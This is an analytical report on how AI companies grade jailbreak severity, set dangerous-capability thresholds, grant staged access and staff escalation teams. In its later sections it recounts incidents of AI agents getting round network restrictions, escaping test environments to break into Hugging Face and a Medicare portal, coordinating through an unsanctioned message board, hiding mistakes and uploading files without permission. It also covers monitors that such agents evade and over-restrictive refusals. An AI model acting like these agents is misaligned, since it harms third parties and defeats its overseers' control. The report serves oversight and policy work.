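Adding the four CJS scores can give a narrow, severe jailbreak the same total as a broad, trivial one. Suppose the first scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. It might let an expert attack one important piece of banking software. The second scores 1, 2, 1 and 1, and gives beginners slightly better help with several kinds of task than they could find elsewhere. Both total 5, so they get the same initial level wherever the cut-offs lie, though most people would want the first fixed sooner.

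One argument for adding the axis scores is that harm is roughly the product of several factors, such as the damage from each attack and the number of attacks. If each extra point multiplied harm by the same amount, points would work like logarithms, and adding them would be equivalent to multiplying the factors. If every point tripled the harm, three extra points would mean 27 times the harm, whether they were all for capability gain or spread over the other axes.

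Anthropic hints at this reasoning when it calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", but it offers no evidence that a point on one axis adds as much severity as a point on another. Moving from a secret technique to a public one might multiply the number of attackers by thousands, while a step in breadth might only double the number of possible targets. Until someone measures these effects, giving every axis the same weight per point is an assumption.

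Anthropic's reasons for raising a level would probably give the banking example a higher one, since a single severe output can justify the increase. The final result then depends on the grader's judgement in the cases where the sum works worst. A decision tree would be more predictable. For example, it could send any jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 to senior staff, whatever its other scores, and use the other axes to set the deadline. OWASP's project has already begun to combine its scores with SSVC's decision trees.

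The rule about zero also creates a sudden jump in severity. Suppose a public prompt works immediately on many hacking tasks. A grader who thinks the help is worth nothing gives it 0 for capability gain and must rate it CJS-0. Another who thinks it is worth a little gives it 1, adds the high scores on the other three axes, and may rate it several levels higher.

### When rival models set the baseline

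Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so jailbreaks of a company's models become less severe as its rivals' models improve. This is reasonable when the rival model is open-weight, such as Kimi K2.7, because nobody can withdraw it.

Discounting help that attackers could also get from a rival's model is less reasonable when that model has safeguards too. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that gives dangerous hacking help when jailbroken. A's graders find that attackers could get the same help by jailbreaking B's model, so they record a capability gain of zero. B's graders do the same with A's model. Both jailbreaks are scored CJS-0, so neither company has to hurry to fix its model, although attackers would lose that help if both did.

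FAR.AI's results suggest that the company with the weakest safeguards could set the standard for everyone. If a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 to find, and Grok could match the output in question, then graders at every other company could cite Grok as an existing source of that output. Anthropic's definition includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, but doesn't specify whether these include a rival's model that an attacker must jailbreak first.

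One solution would be to compare a jailbroken model only with tools that need no jailbreak and with models whose weights are public. Graders could also record how dangerous the output is in absolute terms, alongside the capability gain. A jailbreak that unlocks dangerous but widely available help would then go to a coordinator as a problem for several companies, instead of each company scoring it zero and dropping it.

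### Why a cyber scale does not suit biology

CJS is designed for cyber jailbreaks, and its breadth score would not suit biology. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is sensible because one vulnerability usually affects one product and its owner can patch it. By analogy, a biology jailbreak that works for only one pathogen would also score zero, even though one pathogen may be enough to start a pandemic.

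Ease of weaponization would also mean something different for biology. For hacking, Anthropic mainly measures how much skill and effort with AI models an attacker needs, since the model's output may already be a working program. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A biology scale would also have to estimate how hard those are to obtain, which Anthropic can't test by running a prompt.

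The comparison with experts may also need to change for biology. When CJS graders score capability gain, they consider whether the output is useful to professional hackers, not only to novices. A biology jailbreak might produce nothing new to a trained virologist but let thousands of untrained people attempt something that only virologists could do before. That could be more dangerous than helping experts, so a scale for biology should not lower the score because experts gain nothing.

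Hayum's axes transfer more easily because they don't refer to software. 0DIN already scores jailbreaks in several fields, and one of its tests is about anthrax. Software checks each answer for signs that it covers the subject and contains specific figures, then adds up the weights of the signs it finds. 0DIN accepts scores of 70% or more for its bounty. This method is quick and always gives the same answer the same score, but an answer can show every sign and still be wrong.

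### Whether graders would agree

A common scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores. Neither Anthropic's draft nor Hayum's proposal includes a test of this. The nearest evidence comes from software, where the specialists who checked NIST's database gave identical CVSS answers for only 12% of vulnerabilities. CJS has fewer questions than CVSS, which should make agreement more likely. But even if two graders agreed 80% of the time on each of the four axes, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

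Some of those disagreements would not affect the level, because the sums might be equal or fall in the same band. Others would change it, especially around the jump at zero. The dispute over Fable 5 was of this kind. With CJS, Anthropic and the government could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they could not have used the scale to determine who was right.

Testing whether companies agree on severity would take fairly little work. Two companies could each grade the same 50 old reports, with the dangerous details removed, and publish how often they chose the same level and how often they were two or more levels apart. If they disagreed mostly on one axis, Anthropic and its partners would know which definition to rewrite.

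### Who should do the grading

Developers currently usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. They can do this fastest, and they have information that nobody else has. They can run the model without its safeguards to see the worst that a jailbreak might unlock, and they can search their usage records for people already using the technique.

An AI company that grades jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in the result, because a high grade may mean delaying a launch or annoying customers with stricter filters. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many of these companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies dispute its severity ratings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Publishing the score on each axis, with a short reason, would make self-grading easier to check. If a company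 gives zero for capability gain because other public models can do the same, an outsider with the report could repeat the comparison.

The developer could grade each report first, with an appeal panel hearing only disputes. Cattell and colleagues proposed such a panel for finders whose reports a vendor rejects, and it could also rule on severity. This needs far fewer experts than grading every report twice, and a record of past rulings would help later graders to be consistent. But finders have reason to appeal only when a grade is too low. When a grade is too high, nobody appeals on behalf of the customers who suffer from an unnecessary filter. The panel would also need to see dangerous material, which a finder who has signed an NDA may not be free to send. Appeals take time, so the developer should work from the higher of the two grades until the panel decides.

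An outside body could apply the same standard to every company. The owner of a scale does not have to be the one who applies it. FIRST owns CVSS, for example, but software companies and government analysts do most of the scoring. Moving a jailbreak scale to a body such as OWASP would at least prevent developers from rewriting the definitions to suit themselves, which is Resilient Cyber's main worry about company-owned scales. Applying the scale is harder for an outsider, who may lack access to the unprotected model and the usage records. FAR.AI has shown that an independent group can test several companies' models under identical conditions, though it has ties to developers through its pre-release work for them.

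Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body graded the severity of jailbreaks, each company's rivals would have some influence over its grades, which could prevent the most self-serving ones. But all three would benefit from a lenient standard, and smaller competitors might doubt that they would be treated equally.

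The last option is a government. In a proposal published by CNAS, Hayum argues that CAISI and the NSA should run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. These agencies have no product to sell. They may also know from classified sources what hostile groups can already do, which is the right baseline for measuring capability gain.

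The events of June are a reason for caution, however. Officials acted on evidence they did not publish, and some already distrusted Anthropic. A developer may also hesitate to share a jailbreak with an administration that could respond by taking its model offline. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it carries out hacking operations and may want to keep a useful technique secret.

These options can be combined. The developer could give a provisional grade within a day, since nobody else can do it as quickly, and a second grader from outside the company could check every jailbreak graded CJS-3 or above. The second grader should also recheck a random sample of the jailbreaks graded zero, because a company has little reason to look at those again.

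## Judging reports of dangerous capabilities

How much harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Finding that out is a separate task, and the results may come in a separate report. Suppose a university laboratory connects a public model to protein-design software and asks it to plan changes to a harmless virus, and specialists judge the plans to be as good as their own. The developer needs to know this, even though the laboratory didn't bypass any safeguards.

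An analyst can check a jailbreak by running the prompt again. A dangerous capability is harder to confirm because the claim is about what people could achieve with the model over weeks or months. The evidence is usually test scores, or a trial in which people work with the model and graders judge the results.

The remedies also differ. A filter can stop a jailbreak, but a dangerous ability may call for restricted access, stronger safeguards, or time for defenders to prepare. These steps are far more burdensome than adding a filter, so the leading developers have written down in advance which capabilities would warrant them.

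### The thresholds

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a frontier AI safety policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has been in force since 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026. METR's survey used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

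| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2: replaces the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without human help | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
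| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a goal alone | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: equals giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or fully automates a research team's work |

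The biology thresholds measure a model's help against fixed baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A model that has crossed one of these thresholds therefore stays above it even when a rival releases a better model, whereas a jailbreak's severity score can fall.

None of the biology thresholds includes a test score. Anthropic dropped preset tests in 2024, saying they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It now makes a written argument from all the evidence it has. This lets it use better tests as they appear, but outsiders can't tell in advance which result would count as crossing a threshold.

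### Who decides and what must follow

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that rival models would pose the danger anyway.

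If a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic commits to filter dangerous biology and chemistry, vet users who need exemptions, run bug bounties and strengthen security. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more uses and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. For automated AI research, it promises to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company and to seek outside review of its risk report.

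These commitments are weaker than they used to be. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a model past the AI research threshold, a clear lead over competitors, and no strong argument that the risk is contained.

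At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a threshold can go on general release only after a company governance body finds the safety case adequate.

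In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, because of its strong test results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company isolated test environments, restricted Astra's network access, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity.

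OpenAI acted because it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic has been more willing to proceed when its evidence is unclear. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The same evidence could therefore lead one company to act and not the other. Anthropic has sometimes used the stricter approach too. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier AI research threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model when that threshold became hard to rule out (Anthropic, 2026).

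The current AI research threshold is also in dispute. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to automate AI research fully. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed anyway, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps three. But Anthropic's test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In July it clarified that a large contribution from AI would not count if the pace of overall progress stayed level or slowed. A triager who receives a figure like METR's therefore needs to check what became faster.

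### What a trial with novices can show

For biology, the most direct evidence about CB-1 or OpenAI's High threshold comes from watching novices work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

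This is better evidence than a high score on a written biology test because it measures what people managed to do. It gives a triager good reason to doubt a report that consists only of correct written answers, since a novice may have accurate instructions and still contaminate the cells.

A trial can fail to find a significant difference even when AI has a real effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups, and 5% of novices without AI would finish the tasks. If AI doubled that to 10%, a trial of this size would miss the difference about four times in five. The rate with AI would have to reach about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A doubling would matter a great deal if thousands of people were attempting the tasks.

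The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Anthropic alone introduced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, all stronger than the mid-2025 models. The trial also didn't test experts, whose work CB-2 is about. A triager could cite it to argue that laboratory skill was a serious barrier for novices in 2025, but not to close a report about a model released this autumn.

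### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

In five months, Anthropic assessed three Mythos models against the CB-2 threshold. In June it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it fell short of CB-2. On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biology safeguards unchanged. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

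The wording of Anthropic's higher threshold affects how Mythos 5 is judged. Until February 2026, a model met the threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 comes close to that. Under the present wording, adopted on 26 May, the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. That may well be right, since a model can save an expert team a lot of time without replacing its scarcest member. But Anthropic made the change two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, which was a close call, so it should expect questions about the revision.

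For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time graders thought the work would take without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 |
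| Participants who said they could not have finished in time without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages); 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The first two results suggest that the model is a powerful assistant, although both depend on people's estimates of what they or others could have done without it. The estimated time rose by nearly 80% from one model to the other. The feasibility scores are the best support for Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Both errors show a lack of the judgement that a team would want from a world-leading specialist.

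Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed the answer. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Anthropic has a reason for avoiding fixed scores, but it could announce before each trial which result would make it reconsider. For example, it could say that any report scoring 6 or more for feasibility would trigger a second trial with different experts.

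### Why a test might miss a sudden change

Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' present failures.

Steady improvement at each stage of a project can also produce a jump in how often the whole project succeeds. Anthropic's description of CB-2 covers designing an agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it. Suppose a team using a model has the same, independent chance of success at each of these four stages. At 50% per stage, the team completes the project 6% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 90%, 66%. A company that tracked only completed projects would see few successes for several models and then many.

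Small trials can also miss rare successes. If one expert in 50 could produce a workable plan with the model, 16 experts working separately would have a 72% chance of producing none. Real attackers have no 16-hour limit and can keep trying new methods for as long as the model is available.

Tests have caught at least one big jump, though. In April, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview, and it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Hacking is easier to measure than the ability to design a pathogen, because an exploit either works or fails, often within minutes. Human graders have to judge a plan for a new pathogen, and they can't safely test whether their judgment is right.

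*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, notes that Anthropic depends on such labour-intensive trials. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May, with Claude Opus 4.8. Automated tests are useful because a company can rerun them whenever it updates a model or adds a tool.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's new tests, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have memorised them. But the sample is small, so a model that got 15 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 86%.

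### When the finding comes after release

The university laboratory's report would reach the developer after the developer had made its judgement. The developer may have tested the model without the protein-design software, so the finding does not necessarily mean that the original tests were careless. But if the judgement relied on the model's inability to make feasible plans, and the laboratory has feasible plans from it, the developer should reconsider the judgement.

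Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, but it has no explicit rule for new findings about an existing one. A risk report every three to six months covers all the models in public use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so a finding made in September could wait until February for a full public answer. The policy requires Anthropic to revisit some decisions in light of new information, but only decisions to use models internally between reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report at any time, which might be the quickest formal route.

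OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as a major new feature, makes the previous assessment unreliable. That covers tools OpenAI adds, but not software that a laboratory connects on its own. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a general rule, because it provides for updating a safety case after release as red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) find problems and threat models change. None of the three frameworks gives an outside finder a right to have a capability judgement reopened, or sets a deadline for an answer.

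Under a workable rule, the company would publish the main facts behind its judgement, such as "no plan has scored above 3 for feasibility". A credible report contradicting one of them would go to the person who made the judgement as well as the engineers who maintain the filters. Staff would try to reproduce the finding within days, giving the model the same tools. If they succeeded, the company would apply the protections of the higher threshold while it ran a full trial, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

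Reproducing the finding first is important because protections can also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August for this reason, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A weak report should not be enough to restore all those blocks. If the evidence is strong, the report may have to go beyond the company, and a proposal called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities would send it to the government agencies that prepare defences.

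### Giving defenders access first

Staged access lets a developer use a dangerous capability for defence before the public, including attackers, can get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by giving the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers unknown exploits for almost all the world's software.

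Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction, because the current version has no threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz wondered whether the company had deliberately moved the problem out of the framework and into Glasswing. The year's most consequential capability response took place outside the framework meant to govern it, and no published threshold determined when the restriction should begin or what would justify ending it.

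The benefit depends on how much defenders can fix during their head start, which may be short. Four months after Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic has reported to them.

Early access is also valuable to the organisations that get it, so the choice of partners matters to those left out. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for public rules by Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast. They want any early-access scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities to answer five questions:

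1. Who is eligible? They favour organisations whose failure would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is likely to yield useful findings. The criteria and application process should be public.
2. What must participants do? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, and share what they learn with others in their field.
3. In what order do organisations get access? Access should widen in phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads.
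4. Who coordinates? The authors suggest existing US bodies, such as the councils that bring together companies in each critical industry.
5. Who sets the rules? Participants should know in advance what counts as misuse and what the penalty is.

Comcast runs communications networks, so it would probably qualify under the first criterion. The warning about gaps in coverage is still sound, because an AI company is unlikely to know which obscure control software a regional power grid depends on. If the company invites only its own contacts, it could easily miss the firm that makes that software.

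Glasswing's history shows why the last two questions also matter. Anthropic added partners beyond those the US administration had approved, and officials later suspected one of the new partners of ties to China. An agreed rule on who may approve a new partner would have settled the question before anyone got access. Anthropic has since made eligibility somewhat more open. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

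The life-sciences programme has to work differently because new vaccines or detection systems may take years to develop, far longer than a software patch. Phased access in biology may therefore never lead to a safe general release, and the people who choose the approved users may be making a permanent decision.

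## Company teams that monitor reports and escalate them

After a company grades a jailbreak as critical, it has to alert someone who can restrict the model, and the report may arrive at night or on a weekend. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had only a few hours between the government's demand and the order that followed. That is too little time to work out who decides what, so a company has to settle it beforehand.

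### The people a working process needs

Someone has to read new reports at every hour of the day. A week has 168 hours, so covering this role takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. They have to recognise when a report might be severe and alert somebody who can test it, but they don't have to be biologists or hackers themselves.

The tester needs expert knowledge and access to the model with its safeguards on and off. Few employees will have both, so it makes sense to keep testers on call instead of at a desk overnight. The company needs separate rotas for hacking, biology and misconduct by its own AI agents, because a good virologist may not be able to interpret a network log. An incident lead runs the case, keeps a single record and follows up on each deadline.

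The power to restrict the model is harder to arrange. Suppose a restriction needs the agreement of four managers, and each has a 90% chance of answering within half an hour at night. If their absences are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four will answer in time (0.9^4). Giving each manager a deputy who is equally likely to answer raises that to 96%. A simpler solution is to let one duty officer act alone, within limits. The officer could suspend accounts, switch off a feature or apply a stricter filter for up to 24 hours, while only the chief executive or a named deputy could withdraw the whole model. Executives will delegate more readily if the restriction expires automatically.

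The last role is an external liaison, who informs the finder, other developers, the government, and anyone whose systems an agent has entered. The liaison should handle private warnings separately from public statements, because a victim needs the warning at once, even if lawyers take weeks to review the statement.

### An illustration: the first 24 hours of a severe report

This example is fictional. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a researcher reports a technique that gets a public model to attack company networks. Each deadline runs from the report's arrival.

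| Deadline | Decision | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Could this be severe? | Watcher | Yes; the watcher thanks the finder and calls the hacking tester |
| 2 hours | Does it work? | Tester | Yes, in 6 of 10 attempts; the same requests fail without the technique |
| 2.5 hours | Restrict the model before grading? | Duty officer | Yes; a stricter hacking filter for 24 hours |
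| 5 hours | Is anyone else using it? | Incident lead | Two accounts have sent similar prompts; the lead suspends both |
| 8 hours | How severe is it? | Two graders, working separately | One says high and the other critical; the higher grade stands |
| 10 hours | Which outsiders need a warning? | Liaison | Government testers and three other developers; they get a description without the full prompt |
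| 20 hours | Does a narrower filter work? | Tester | Not yet; it misses 4 of 30 variations that the engineers had not seen |
| 24 hours | Extend, narrow or lift the restriction? | Chief executive | Extends it by 48 hours; the board's safety committee gets a copy of the decision |

The duty officer acts more than five hours before the graders finish. Ten attempts are weak evidence for a permanent product change but enough to justify a one-day filter. Security workers will lose some legitimate help that weekend, which is a reason to review the filter on time.

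If nobody makes a decision by its deadline, the case should also pass automatically to the next person up. Without this rule, the model stays unchanged by default when a tester sleeps through the call.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised a round-the-clock team to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels". The announcement did not list the channels, give a starting date or set a response time. Anthropic also promised immediate mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, but only after it has confirmed their severity, so a slow confirmation would not break the promise. The company said it would quickly notify government officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards.

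In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's hacking safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so it can find people when it needs them. But a night rota has to be staffed for years, even though most nights are quiet. The new classifier for Fable 5, the repair Anthropic has described in most detail, took nearly three weeks, but that was before the new team existed.

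OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides the life of OpenAI's models into research, use by staff, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The second stage is risky because a model that staff use in their daily work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them.

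OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run should continue without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI is not yet promising the standard of proof required in aviation or nuclear power.

For emergencies, OpenAI built a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts the model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include an off switch.

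The best evidence of how this works in practice is an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running until two and a half hours had passed. Most of the delay came after a person had the alert, and a halt that takes 35 seconds does not shorten the time people spend deciding.

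*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, in The Next Web, describes a stricter rule that OpenAI had set a month earlier, in August. Staff get an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if they cannot clear it in that window. If that rule already covered the September job, OpenAI sent the alert on time but stopped the run about two hours late. OpenAI now stops a job without waiting for a human decision when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers, though the event had done little apparent harm.

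Monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. An agent that plans a breach without writing the plan down would be harder to catch than the one in September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

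| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–5 July | An internal software store at OpenAI fails, and staff begin treating the failure as a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents in new hacking tests start a message board on the same store |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
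| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learns that the two attacks are the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July, but METR puts its start on 11 July. Counting from either start date, OpenAI took more than a week to recognise what its agents had done.

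OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack on 5 July. Agents had been passing messages through the software store, and after the failure staff stopped them from posting there. But the agents found another way to leave messages in the same store, as Fortune (2026) described in August. The fix blocked one method without stopping the behaviour, just as a narrow filter blocks only one jailbreak prompt. Meanwhile, OpenAI started tens of thousands of new agents that depended on the store. The open security incident was a good reason to hold those runs, but that required someone who knew about it and had the authority to make the research team wait.

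*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring helps staff see such signs, but they also need clearer authority to act on them. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails it already used on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It therefore had suitable monitoring technology in July but had not applied it to this research. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which models can operate tools.

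The first escalation outside OpenAI came from the victim, Hugging Face. It caught and contained the attack, and had reported it to law enforcement by the time it disclosed the attack publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosure that day but had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials OpenAI was calling about. OpenAI publicly named its models the next day. Its staff told people quickly once they understood what had happened, so the failure lay mainly in the two weeks before that.

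When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with Claude Fable 5 and an older Opus model, both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model without such restrictions. A company whose filters block this kind of work should have someone on call who can exempt an attack victim within an hour.

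### Why Australia heard about the Medicare breach in September

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

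The delay has two likely explanations. OpenAI's staff may have found the breach only when they reviewed old records, in which case nobody could have told Canberra in June. Or they may have known earlier but had no rule making anyone responsible for telling the system's owner. The dates alone do not show which is right, and each could explain part of the delay. To settle it, OpenAI would have to publish the date an employee first recognised what the agent had done.

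Some evidence supports the first explanation. The breach took place before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI monitored research much less. OpenAI was also finding other old cases. On 16 September it disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October, in which models had, for example, hidden mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without permission.

The second explanation is consistent with a new procedure for disclosing such cases, which OpenAI announced the same day. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track.

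A breach like the Medicare one would probably go on the slow track. OpenAI has good reason to investigate carefully before publishing an account, since early details could be wrong or could help someone repeat the attack. But the people who run the portal should be told sooner, because they may need to close a hole or warn patients. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating but isn't required to. A firm deadline, such as 24 hours after staff identify whose system an agent entered, would fix this without rushing the investigation. Some governments already set legal deadlines for certain incidents.

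### When graders answer to the people launching the product

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday, and on Monday a grader who works for the head of the product receives a report that might justify a delay. Even without lying, the grader may favor a lower rating. They may ask for one more test before calling the flaw critical but accept the first test that makes it look minor, or choose the lower of two levels when the call is close.

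Research teams face a similar pressure. The most active model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI had no plans to release, so no launch depended on ignoring the warning signs. But stopping the tests would have meant losing time and results. OpenAI has since shown that it will accept such losses. In August it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on a model it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It did so after a very public embarrassment, though, so the pause is weak evidence of how the company would treat a warning that no outsider knew about.

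#### A separate reporting line

The most direct remedy is to have graders report to someone with no stake in the launch, such as a chief risk officer whose pay does not depend on sales. This removes most of the pressure in close calls. It also creates an opposite bias, because graders who lose nothing when a launch is delayed may rate too many reports as critical.

It helps to separate the grade from the decision to launch. The graders set the grade, and nobody in the product team can change it. The head of the product may still launch, but must sign a statement explaining why. This keeps business judgement with the people responsible for it and leaves a record in case they are wrong.

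#### Notice to the board

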